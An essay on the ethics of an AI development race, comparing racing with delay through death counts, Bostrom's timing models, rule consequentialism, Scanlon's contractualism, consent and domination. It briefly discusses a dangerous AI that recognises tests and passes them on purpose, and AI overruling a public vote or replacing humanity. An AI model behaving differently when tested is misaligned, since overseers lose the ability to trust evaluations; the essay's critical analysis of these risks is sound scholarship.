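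The results have exceptions. In the right-hand column, two teams that know everything are safer than two that know only their own capability. More teams can also lower the risk if capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut corners.

Nobody has measured μ or e for a real company, so the percentages are not forecasts. A critic can still use the model to argue that danger rises with enmity and usually with the number of racers, and that merging projects or building trust would reduce it. But the model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, whereas some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so racers will do it anyway. The model also leaves out anything teams could learn by waiting, so a critic who wants a delay has to argue separately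 that researchers would use the extra years to make the technology safer.

### Deaths from racing and deaths from delay

In the running example they would, because the risk of catastrophe is assumed to drop from 10% to 2% if both developers hold back for five years.

To be generous to the racers, suppose that the technology, if it works, immediately ends all other deaths. Delay then costs the life of everyone who dies in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year. Counting only people now alive, and treating that toll as constant, the comparison is:

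| | Race now | Hold back for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths while waiting | 0 | 310 million |
| Expected deaths from catastrophe | 800 million | 154 million |
| Total | 800 million | 464 million |

The 154 million is 2% of the 7.69 billion people who would still be alive after five years. Racing leads to 336 million more expected deaths, even though the assumption about cures is about as favourable to racing as it could be. Holding back results in fewer expected deaths until the delay reaches about ten and a half years. If the technology prevented only half of the yearly deaths, each year of delay would add half as many deaths, and the break-even point would be about 21 years.

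The answer depends just as much on what the delay achieves. If five years of safety work brought the risk down only to 7%, holding back would lead to about 848 million deaths, and racing would be better. The risk has to fall below about 6.4% for the five-year wait to be worthwhile. As a rough rule, each year of delay has to remove about 0.8 percentage points of risk, because 62 million people are about 0.8% of 8 billion.

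Counting deaths gives each one the same weight. Those who die because the technology is delayed would mostly be old, while a catastrophe would also kill children, so counting lost years instead would strengthen the case for holding back if lifespans stayed ordinary. But if the technology let survivors live for centuries, a woman of ninety who died just before it arrived would lose nearly as many years as a child.

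The count so far is person-affecting: it includes only the interests of people who already exist. On an impersonal view, it also matters whether future generations come to exist and how well they live. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate, based on assumptions Bostrom considers conservative, that 10¹⁶ people may yet live on Earth. An extra eight percentage points of extinction risk then means 800 trillion fewer expected lives, a total hardly affected by the 310 million people who die during a five-year delay. The delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by as little as three in a hundred million.

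A number that large can also count against delay. If delay raised the chance of extinction from some other cause, such as an engineered pandemic, by four in a hundred million, that increase alone would outweigh all the lives that early cures could save. On the impersonal view, then, the critic is comparing one extinction risk with another, and the deaths of people waiting for cures barely affect the result.

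Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning but calls it "an impractical detour", because within a few years AI may threaten everyone now alive. He is right that the critic in the running example does not need it, but she would need it, or some other argument, if she wanted to delay the technology for thirty years.

### Bostrom's argument for launching soon

Bostrom spent much of his career warning about superintelligence and has usually argued from the impersonal view. In his 2026 paper he adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Critics often compare it to Russian roulette, but a person can avoid the danger of roulette by declining to play, whereas everyone now alive will eventually die even if superintelligence is never built.

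He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left to live on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

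(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is a result about average years of life, and Bostrom does not offer it as a level of risk that anybody should accept. It also assumes that the alternative is never building the technology, which most people who want A and B to hold back are not asking for.

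Bostrom therefore goes on to ask how long to wait. Let p be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before the launch, and m₁ the death rate afterwards. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Each extra year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they reach it, and the best moment comes when these effects balance.

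If the risk in the running example falls at a steady rate over the five years, r is about 0.32. With Bostrom's death rates, the best wait is then about thirteen months, and launching at that point carries a 7% risk. Launching immediately would also give more expected years of life than a five-year delay, 1,260 compared with about 1,215. Counting deaths gave the opposite result, favouring the delay by a wide margin.

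The conflict comes from m₀, which Bostrom sets at a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year for everyone, to get an average of 40 remaining years. At that rate nearly 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies. Most people die old, so few of today's population will die in the next five years. With the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, the formula gives a best wait of about 4.8 years. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so this correction matters less for long delays, but it is large for the delays A and B are considering.

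Bostrom's later models add other considerations. In one he discounts future years by 3% a year, so that distant centuries count for little. In another he also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good. He then allows for people's reluctance to stake the years they have on the chance of many more. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how much these choices matter when the initial risk is 50%:

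| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | Wait 29.1 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good afterwards | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years |
| The same, with reluctance to gamble | Wait 4.4 years | Wait 8.4 years |

Both of the "launch at once" results occur when safety progress is slow. If research barely reduces the risk, waiting gains almost nothing, so launching immediately is the best choice in the model. Changing only how people value the distant future, and not the facts about AI, makes a 29-year wait the best choice instead.

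### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not proceed at a steady rate. Bostrom argues that until an AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the AGI, they can probe it, restrict it and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects very fast progress for some weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year, after which the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to hurry towards AGI and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

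He also models a developer that does not know how dangerous its system is and tests it repeatedly. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. The developer does best to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails, rather than fix a launch date in advance. With these tests, the developer usually launches within a year or two, unless the system was very dangerous to begin with.

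He does not recommend any of this as policy, partly because nobody controls the timing and partly because an attempt to pause could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones. It might exempt the armed forces and so push the work into secret military projects. It might also let hardware improve until progress resumed in a dangerous leap. An international ban might tempt some countries to cheat, or require so much surveillance that the world became less free. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

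Bostrom therefore finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he admits that leads in AI now last only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

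This makes his paper less useful to racers than his advice to hurry suggests. He expects the pause before deployment to add the most safety per month of delay, but a close race makes that pause hard to take. If A and B reach AGI in the same month and distrust each other, each will be afraid to stop. A defender who cites "swift to harbor" should explain how the racers will slow down once they reach AGI. If they plan to do so by agreement, they should start negotiating before then.

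### What Häggström says the models leave out

Häggström criticises the paper harshly in *Full speed ahead!*, though he names Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because he says it lets Bostrom publish calculations that favour haste and disown the recommendation when anyone objects. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study this perspective now and postpone the impersonal one. He also fears that company leaders such as Dario Amodei will read the paper as encouragement.

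The charge is only partly fair. Bostrom states the restriction, and the subtitle mentions "existing people". Philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it. But the paper presents the surgery analogy as the appropriate way to think about superintelligence, without adding that it is appropriate only if future generations do not count. A reader who remembers only the analogy will come away with a stronger conclusion than the models support.

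Häggström also objects that the models measure well-being and mostly leave out what people want. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would think the question mad. Telling her that she is confused about her own preferences, and launching the AI on her behalf, would be a kind of paternalism. He complains too that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

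Bostrom does discuss people's concern for others, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel out. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers. This seems right for families. But many people also want humanity to continue after they and everyone they love are gone, and nothing comparable in favor of hurrying cancels that wish. People alive today have this wish, so even someone who cares only about existing people has to take it into account if people's wishes matter as well as how long they live.

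A footnote in Bostrom shows how much the models leave out. He writes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at the launch. The go/no-go model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a launch that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% very long lives. Hardly anyone would approve of the second launch. For anyone who wants humanity to survive, the first is even worse, because it will probably leave nobody alive. A consequentialist can reject both, because she can count the survival of humanity, or a fair distribution of life, as part of what makes an outcome good.

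### How much risk anyone should accept

Some people prefer to skip the long calculation and name the highest chance of extinction from AI they would accept, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls their Faust parameter. According to Häggström, Aaronson sets his own at 2%, reasoning that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save us from them. The risk from A and B is right at his limit if both hold back, and five times his limit if they race.

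A limit on acceptable risk has to cover the whole of AI development. If OpenAI accepted a 2% risk when it released one model, it could use the same reasoning for the next, and so could its competitors. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82% after ten and 49% after 35. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each could carry only about 0.06%. The risks of real releases are not independent, since developers may learn something from a safe release about the next one, but later models are also more capable. A company that declares a limit should therefore say how much of it earlier releases have used.

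Häggström does not give an exact value for his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He also hesitates to set it by arithmetic alone. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, which is a great many for one product. But philosophers have long disputed whether people should act on tiny probabilities of enormous losses, and a rule against every such risk would prohibit even ordinary acts like crossing the street.

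A worse problem is that nobody can measure the probabilities, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Suppose that holding back for five years always removes four-fifths of the risk, as it does for A and B. Counting only people alive today, the delay is then worthwhile if racing carries a risk above about 4.8%. Soares described experts whose estimates range from 2% to above 90%. At 2%, racing leads to 160 million expected deaths and holding back leads to 341 million, so the objection fails. At 90%, racing leads to 7.2 billion and holding back to 1.7 billion.

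Testing will not easily settle the matter. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet, and that a system able to recognise a test may behave better than usual during it. Bostrom's model of testing assumes that the chance of failing a test equals the chance of catastrophe. If a dangerous system can pass on purpose, the developer learns much less from a run of passes than the model implies.

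The critic should state the threshold her case needs and argue that the risk is probably above it, rather than defend an exact estimate. The claim that the risk exceeds about 5% is easier to defend than the claim that it exceeds 50%. Häggström adds that the burden of proof should fall on the developers, who ought to show before deployment that the risk is small. That demand is reasonable when the loss would be irreversible, but it needs a further argument, because an expected-value calculation gives no reason to treat an unproven danger differently from an unproven cure.

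### The charge against utilitarians

*Suicidal Compassion*, published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues that utilitarians inside the AI companies might gamble with human extinction. It criticizes total utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, regardless of who has it. The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* attributes the article to Dan Hendrycks.

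If AI systems can feel pleasure, their pleasure counts as much as ours. If they can also feel more of it than we can for the same energy, a utilitarian seems committed to giving them nearly all resources. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have discussed such "super-beneficiaries", along with a compromise that would give them 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. AI Frontiers questions whether anybody could control the outcome precisely enough to guarantee humans their share. Suppose the public voted to keep people in charge of AI. A utilitarian employee of an AI company who thought this would prevent trillions of happy digital minds from existing might release a system that could overrule the vote, even at some risk of extinction.

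The essay's evidence that such employees exist is thin. It cites a single estimate, by the researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. It also lists marriages, a shared house and other ties between company leaders and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. But friends and spouses can disagree about moral philosophy, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

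Defenders of impartiality can reply that unwelcome conclusions do not make a theory false. Impartial concern for others also required slave owners to free their slaves, and they did not welcome that conclusion. Eigenism, the alternative that AI Frontiers recommends, weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. This allows parents to put their children first, but it could also excuse much nationalism. It also weakens the objection to an AI race, because A's government could give less weight to the people of B's country when deciding how much danger to impose on them.

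Utilitarians can add that racing is usually wrong on their theory. They count every death equally, and the totals for A and B favour holding back. Those who also count future people have even more reason for caution. Bostrom argued in 2003 that this justifies very long delays if they make extinction less likely.

That last reply is weaker than it looks. The prospect of 10¹⁶ future people made caution overwhelmingly important, but the total view gives no particular reason to require that they be human. If AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with happy machines, a total utilitarian might have to call the result an improvement. AI Frontiers reports that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished threats to intelligent life from threats to humans, because one can occur without the other. So a critic who appeals to the future but rejects Sutton's view that successors could replace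 us needs a premise that isn't part of total utilitarianism.

The charge also does not apply to Bostrom's 2026 argument, which sets digital minds aside and counts only people alive today. Consequentialists can be led to gamble either by giving the future enormous weight or by giving it none, and removing every total utilitarian from the companies would address only the first case.

### Rules in place of calculations

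Many consequentialists distrust case-by-case calculation for the more ordinary reason that the people who do it have something to gain. The head of A has to estimate his own company's risk, and he will be tempted to guess low. Rule consequentialism addresses this by holding that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. For instance, a developer may not lie about its safety tests, even when it calculates that a lie would do more good than harm, because the world would be much worse if developers lied whenever they reached that conclusion.

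If A and B both accept the rule "hold back", the expected toll is 464 million deaths. If both accept "race if you think you should", they will probably both race, and the toll is 800 million. A therefore breaks the better rule by racing, however careful it believes it is. A rule against gambling with human survival for a greater total would likewise apply to the utilitarian employee who is sure his case is the exception.

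The rule would be best if everyone followed it, but other people may not. Suppose B ignores the rule and is so careless that the risk is 12% when B races alone, instead of the usual 8%. If A obeys, the expected toll is 960 million deaths. If A races too and sometimes finishes first, it is 800 million. Obeying the rule then adds 160 million expected deaths, so it is odd for a consequentialist to recommend it.

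Rule consequentialists have recognized this problem. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), the philosopher Brad Hooker asks what would follow if an overwhelming majority, roughly 90% of people, accepted a rule, so good rules already allow for some people who don't accept them. This works for promises and theft, where a few offenders do limited harm. It works badly for superintelligence, because nine careful developers cannot undo what a tenth releases. Hooker also includes a rule that people should break the other rules when necessary to prevent a disaster. But A says it is racing against B to prevent a disaster, so this exception brings back the calculation that the rule was meant to replace.

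A conditional rule does better. It could require developers to hold back as long as the others do, and otherwise to do whatever most reduces the total danger while they keep seeking an agreement. With the original figures, A should hold back even if B races, because the risk is 8% if A holds back and 10% if A races too. If B is reckless, A may race. Since every developer is inclined to think its rival is the reckless one, the rule should also require A to prove that B is reckless to someone outside the company before racing.

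## Objecting on grounds of what can be justified to each person

A consequentialist prefers 464 million expected deaths to 800 million, regardless of who dies. But suppose that holding back protected mostly young people and deprived many old people of their last chance of a cure. If one of those old people complained, the consequentialist could only point to the totals. Contractualists think that she deserves a reason she could accept as one person among others, and that a better total may not be such a reason.

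### Scanlon's test

Scanlon set out the theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Rethink Priorities' essay on charitable giving, *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation), condenses it into two claims: an act is wrong because the person doing it cannot justify it to others, and she cannot justify it if somebody else could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. Utilitarians agree that wrong acts are unjustifiable, but they think this is because such acts do less good than the alternatives, whereas Scanlon thinks being unjustifiable to somebody is what makes an act wrong.

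In one of Scanlon's examples, a technician called Jones is trapped against live wires in a television station during the World Cup final. Stopping the painful shocks would mean cutting off the broadcast for ten minutes. A principle of doing whatever helps the most people would leave him there. Jones can reasonably reject it, because his pain is far worse than anything a viewer would suffer from the interruption. The millions of viewers cannot combine their disappointment into one large complaint, since Scanlon allows only personal reasons, which concern the well-being, claims or status of a particular individual. To reject a principle because of the burden it puts on him, Jones must show that this burden is worse than what the alternatives would impose on anybody else.

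To apply the test to A, the critic states a principle that would permit racing, for instance that a developer may race if it expects to do more good than harm. She lists the people who would have to live with that principle and looks for the strongest complaint any one of them has. Then she does the same for a principle that requires A and B to hold back. Racing is wrong if the strongest complaint against permitting it is greater than the strongest complaint against requiring them to hold back.

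Everyone in the same position must be able to use the principle. The head of A may prefer "the most careful developer may race", but the head of B will think B is the most careful developer. People living under that principle would in practice face two racers, and they can object to it for that reason.

Some common defences of racing fail this test quickly. The head of A can complain that by holding back he would lose money and the pleasure of being first, but that loss is small next to somebody's life. Even if A has a million shareholders, they cannot pool their losses any more than the football viewers can, and neither can a billion customers who would otherwise get better software five years sooner. A consequentialist would have to add up all these losses. The serious complaints against restraint come from people who might die during the delay.

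### People who will never be born

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons a contractualist might give for thinking human extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it would cause psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two are admissible, because they are burdens on particular people. Nobody suffers from never having existed, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a loss to any individual.

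This removes the 10¹⁶ future people whose lives dominated the impersonal calculation. Some philosophers reply that nothing in contractualism rules out a claim to come into existence. But Rethink Priorities argues that even if possible people had such claims, the claims would be extremely weak. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so any particular child of theirs was very unlikely to exist. A contractualist discounts each possible person's claim by those odds and cannot add the claims together.

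This helps a critic respond to Sutton and others who would welcome a digital successor. If the successor kills a person, they cannot answer that person's complaint by describing how happy the successor will be.

But anyone who believes that extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths needs a reason from outside Scanlon's contractualism. If everybody freely decided to have no more children, humanity would die out, and a contractualist could object only to whatever the last generations suffered. If a catastrophe killed 8 billion people, each victim would have no stronger complaint than someone killed in a car crash. Scanlon does let the number of people break a tie between equally strong complaints, so a rescuer should save two people rather than one.

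### Prospects and outcomes

The technician's case involves no uncertainty, whereas A will probably not kill anyone by racing. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried's remark that even someone who points a gun at your head and pulls the trigger is not certain to hurt you. The gun might misfire. Nearly every harm begins as a risk, so contractualists have to decide how risk affects the strength of a complaint.

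On the ex ante version, they judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. On the ex post version, they judge it by the harm to those it finally strikes. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version with an example that Rüger retells. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
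- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the other children.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children and does nothing for 1,000 others, whose names the doctors already know.

Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child called Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. She can expect 8 from Vaccine 1 and 9.99 from Vaccine 2, so someone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, Frick can tell each child that the doctors did what was in that child's best interest. He could not say this about Vaccine 3 to the 1,000 named children, so he ranks it below Vaccine 1.

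On the ex post version, the doctors should choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 2, because about 1,000 children will die if they choose Vaccine 2, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who limps. The same reasoning counts against much of ordinary life. In any large country that lets people drive, somebody is sure to die on the roads this year, and that person has a stronger complaint than anyone who would have to take the train instead. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the dilemma this creates. Ex post objections make it difficult to justify the risks of most public policy, but if contractualists consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from adding up costs and benefits. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

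The ex post version is strict, but it is a poor basis for objecting to a race that risks extinction. In the vaccine case, some child will almost certainly die. If A and B race, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies as a result and a 10% chance that everybody does. If they hold back, and the technology would have cured fatal diseases, somebody is certain to die for lack of it. Anyone who considers only what is certain to happen to somebody will therefore prefer the race.

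Rüger offers a more careful version, in which contractualists also consider how likely it is that enough people will die to outweigh the complaints on the other side. A 10% chance of 8 billion deaths would then count heavily, but how heavily depends on a full account he gives elsewhere. Until somebody applies such an account to extinction, the ex ante version gives the critic clearer guidance.

On that version, everyone alive can complain that racing adds eight percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Few people would accept such a risk to get better software sooner or to make a stranger rich. Rethink Priorities concludes that contractualists should generally give to the global poor rather than try to prevent extinction, partly because it assumes that such efforts lower the risk by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. It acknowledges that this would change if AI posed a large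 enough danger to people now alive and donors could reduce that danger enough. The eight points that A and B would add by racing are 800 times the reduction it assumes. A and B would also be creating the danger, whereas a donor who buys bed nets is only choosing whom to rescue.

### A 30-year-old and an 80-year-old

The eight points are the same for everybody, but the risk of dying during the wait depends on age. Suppose again that the technology, if it works, immediately ends all other deaths. A 30-year-old has about a 0.1% chance of dying in any year. If A and B hold back for five years, her chance of dying in that time is 0.5%, and she then faces a 2% chance of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 2.5%. An 80-year-old has about a 6% chance of dying each year. His chance of dying during the wait is 26.6%, and the risk of catastrophe brings his total to about 28%.

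| Chance of dying | Both hold back | Both race |
|---|---|---|
| **30-year-old** | 2.5% | 10% |
| **80-year-old** | 28% | 10% |

The 30-year-old can complain that racing adds 7.5 points to her risk, and the 80-year-old can complain that holding back adds 18 points to his. His complaint is stronger, so if only the strongest complaint matters, A and B should race, even though holding back leads to 336 million fewer expected deaths. Holding back leads to fewer deaths because most people are young, but a contractualist is not supposed to add up complaints across people.

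With these figures, anyone whose yearly risk of death is above about 1.7% does better if both race. In a rich country, that is roughly the risk at age 70. Some younger people have stronger complaints than the 80-year-old. A 30-year-old man with a cancer that will certainly kill him within five years faces almost certain death if A and B hold back and a 10% risk of death if they race, so restraint raises his risk by about 90 percentage points.

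The critic could soften the ban on adding complaints together. In an example from Rethink Priorities, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. Amy's complaint is fifty times as strong as each of theirs, and a contractualist should probably save her, even though two of the others would be expected to die. But if 1,000 people each had a 49% chance, the contractualist could save them instead, because their complaints are nearly as strong as Amy's. With this limited form of aggregation, the billions of people below the break-even age might outweigh the 80-year-old, whose complaint is 2.4 times as strong as the 30-year-old's. The cancer patient's complaint is twelve times as strong as the 30-year-old's. Nobody has a precise rule for how close in strength complaints must be before they can be added together.

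### Answering the older person

Most people think that a duty not to endanger others is weightier than a duty to benefit them. For example, they think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. If developer A races, it may kill the 30-year-old, whereas if it holds back, it fails to rescue the 80-year-old from old age, which A did not cause. For her complaint to outweigh his, A's duty not to endanger her has to count about 2.4 times as much as its duty to help him. It has to count twelve times as much for her complaint to outweigh the cancer patient's.

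Those weights may be reasonable, but the surgeon's case doesn't establish them, because the surgeon uses the person he kills, while a catastrophe would be an unwanted side effect. People accept some risk of harmful side effects in order to rescue someone, as when an ambulance speeds through traffic. But they would not accept an ambulance that added eight percentage points to every pedestrian's risk of death.

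The 80-year-old might reply that a government that bans racing not only fails to help him but also stops others from helping him. This is a better argument against a ban than against A's own decision to wait. Still, police who stop an ambulance from driving down a crowded pavement have not wronged the patient inside. A dying man may take an experimental drug if it endangers only him, but he may not insist that everyone else take it too, as racing would in effect require. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery leaves out this difference.

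The critic can also question whether the 80-year-old would benefit at all. Suppose the technology prevents only a tenth of deaths in its first five years. Delay then raises his risk of dying by 2.7 percentage points, while racing raises his risk of catastrophe by 8. Even allowing for the chance that he would have died within five years without a catastrophe, his risk of dying is about 32% if both race and 28% if both hold back, so he no longer has a complaint against restraint. He would have one only if the technology prevented more than about a quarter of deaths among people his age.

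The system would have to produce cures very soon to help most people of 80, because a treatment for ageing that takes ten years to test would come too late for them. The critic can't dismiss such cures just because nobody has seen them, since nobody has seen a catastrophe of this kind either. She can say that the cures depend on further steps after the launch, including trials and manufacture, whereas the catastrophe in her example does not. If someone showed her good evidence that the system would quickly cure the diseases of old age, she would have to take the older person's complaint more seriously.

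Scanlon's test also requires her to compare racing with every alternative. A and B might hold back on the general system and put more effort into narrower tools for medical research. If these tools saved some older people without adding to the risk, older people would have a weaker complaint against restraint, and the 30-year-old would be no less safe. Whether this is possible depends on how far medical progress depends on the general system.

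### What an average can hide

Giving every 30-year-old the same 0.1% risk conceals differences between them, since about five in a thousand will die during a five-year delay, some from illnesses they already have. Critics of Frick have studied cases like this, in which someone is certain to be harmed and the risk looks equal only because we don't know who it will be.

Rüger changes Frick's Vaccine 3 so that the doctors know it will fail for exactly 1,000 children but have lost the records of which ones. Each child now has the same prospects as with Vaccine 2, so Frick has to permit it. Rüger thinks losing the records should make no moral difference, because the same number of children are doomed. He then imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate boxes. One box is ordinary glass, and a bullet will kill the person inside. The other 25 are heavy glass, which will stop a bullet but break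 and disfigure the person inside, leaving them a life worth 9.5 out of 10. You must choose whether the villain fires at the one box or at the 25.

If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will say you should spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has better prospects if the villain fires at the one (an expected 9.62) than if he fires at the 25 (9.52). Frick is therefore committed to letting the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger objects that this sacrifices one person's life to spare many others a much smaller harm, the kind of trade-off contractualists wanted to avoid.

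Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, traces ex-ante contractualism's trouble to a hidden conflict of interest. In his example, a vaccine kills anyone with a certain gene. Exactly ten people in the town have the gene, but nobody knows who they are. Without the vaccine, everyone loses a finger. If the town is large enough, the vaccine is in each person's interest as far as anyone can tell, but many people still find giving it wrong. Ossenkopp proposes a version of the theory that accounts for how one person's outcome depends on another's.

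A catastrophe that kills everybody involves no such conflict, since nobody survives at the expense of the victims. These objections therefore do not affect the 30-year-old's complaint about the eight points. They do strengthen the case against waiting, because a young person with an undetected tumour is like the people with the gene. With full information, he would have nearly the same complaint as the cancer patient. The objections support the critic when the disaster is smaller. If a developer says that its product adds only a tiny risk to each person's life, but a cyberattack is sure to shut down some region's hospitals, the people of that region have a complaint that doesn't show up in the average.

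Frick acknowledges a case where his own theory goes too far. A miner called Jones is trapped and will die unless the company rescues him. The company could instead spend the money to lower the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones, whose complaint is the strongest, though the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, it would save twenty on average, and Frick thinks the company should let Jones die once the number of other miners is large enough. To explain this, he adds a non-contractualist principle about the overall loss of life. Rüger considers this ad hoc and notes that ex post contractualists could adopt the same principle.

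The cancer patient is in Jones's position. If twenty expected deaths might outweigh Jones's complaint, 336 million expected deaths can surely outweigh the patient's. But a critic who argues this way is again relying on the total number of expected deaths, and should acknowledge that.

People accept the dangers of traffic partly because drivers carry insurance and have to compensate those they injure. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims should be compensated, since a person who accepted a good bet has no complaint when he loses it. If compensation is part of what justifies ordinary risks, racing to build AI lacks that justification, because extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it.

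### Consent

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it begins to open and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing them all. The suggestion is mad, but the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the 8 billion people his company may be putting at risk.

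The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose argument Häggström reports, sees a problem with requiring AI developers to get everyone's informed consent, as doctors must get a patient's before they operate. If every affected person has a veto, one refusal can stop any project that affects many people, and hardly anyone could have built a railway. But without a veto people cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it would then be misleading to speak of informed consent.

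Scanlon's test avoids this problem because it concerns what people could reasonably reject, and people sometimes reject things for bad reasons. A man who would block a new hospital because he dislikes its look has no reasonable objection to it. The test can therefore be used for large projects, but someone has to decide which objections are reasonable. If the head of A decides, he will be inclined to find objections to A's work unreasonable.

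Häggström concludes that the companies need collective democratic consent instead. He thinks they would need it even if nobody died, because they plan to transform the labour market and every other part of society. Such consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters were well informed about it. He wrote in August 2025 that none of this existed.

An election would be better than a decision by a few executives, but it would not resolve every complaint. Suppose most voters in A's country are over 70 and vote to race because they hope for a cure. They have outvoted the 30-year-old, but her risk is still 7.5 points higher. If she had a fair chance to persuade them, she may have to accept the law, as people do on other subjects. But a farmer in Nigeria had no vote. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so even a unanimous American electorate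 could not consent for the other 96%.

Polls are a poorer substitute for consent. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, most Americans wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree that it is safe, which makes it hard for a company to claim that the public has silently agreed to a race. But the institute campaigns for a ban, and people can favour waiting without having thought about what an 80-year-old might lose by it. To get closer to informed consent, pollsters would have to tell people in many countries what the risk is with and without a delay, how long the delay would last and what people might lose by it. Even if a majority then agreed to the risk, it could agree only on its own behalf.

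### Being subject to someone else's decision

Scanlon allows people to object on grounds of their status as well as their well-being, so an objection need not depend on anybody's chance of dying. The head of A decides whether 8 billion people face a greater or smaller risk of extinction, and they cannot dismiss him, appeal against his decision or make him explain it. They could object to his having this power even if he used it wisely.

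The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed a similar idea about freedom. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. Pettit calls this domination, and one person can dominate another without ever harming him.

The 80-year-old and the 30-year-old can both complain that they have no say, so this complaint is useful to a critic whose other arguments divide the old from the young. It would still hold if the danger turned out to be only 1%, though it would matter less.

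But the complaint supports control over the developers more directly than it supports a slower pace. If A holds back for five years because its chief executive feels cautious this year, everyone else still depends on his mood. Answering the complaint would require a public body that can inspect A and stop it, and that the people affected can hold to account. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will use external auditors, who would meet part of this requirement if somebody outside the companies could act on their findings. The accord is voluntary, so at present a company can ignore the auditors.

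The complaint also applies to some remedies. A world authority with the power to shut down any data centre could dominate people, especially if it had to watch everyone to do its job. A critic who objects to A's unaccountable power should therefore say who would oversee the regulators. The complaint would be far stronger than it is today if A's system gave its owner a decisive advantage over armies and governments, because no court could then enforce a judgment against the owner.

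### The right to life

Human rights law already gives individuals claims against governments that endanger them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI because of the threat of extinction.

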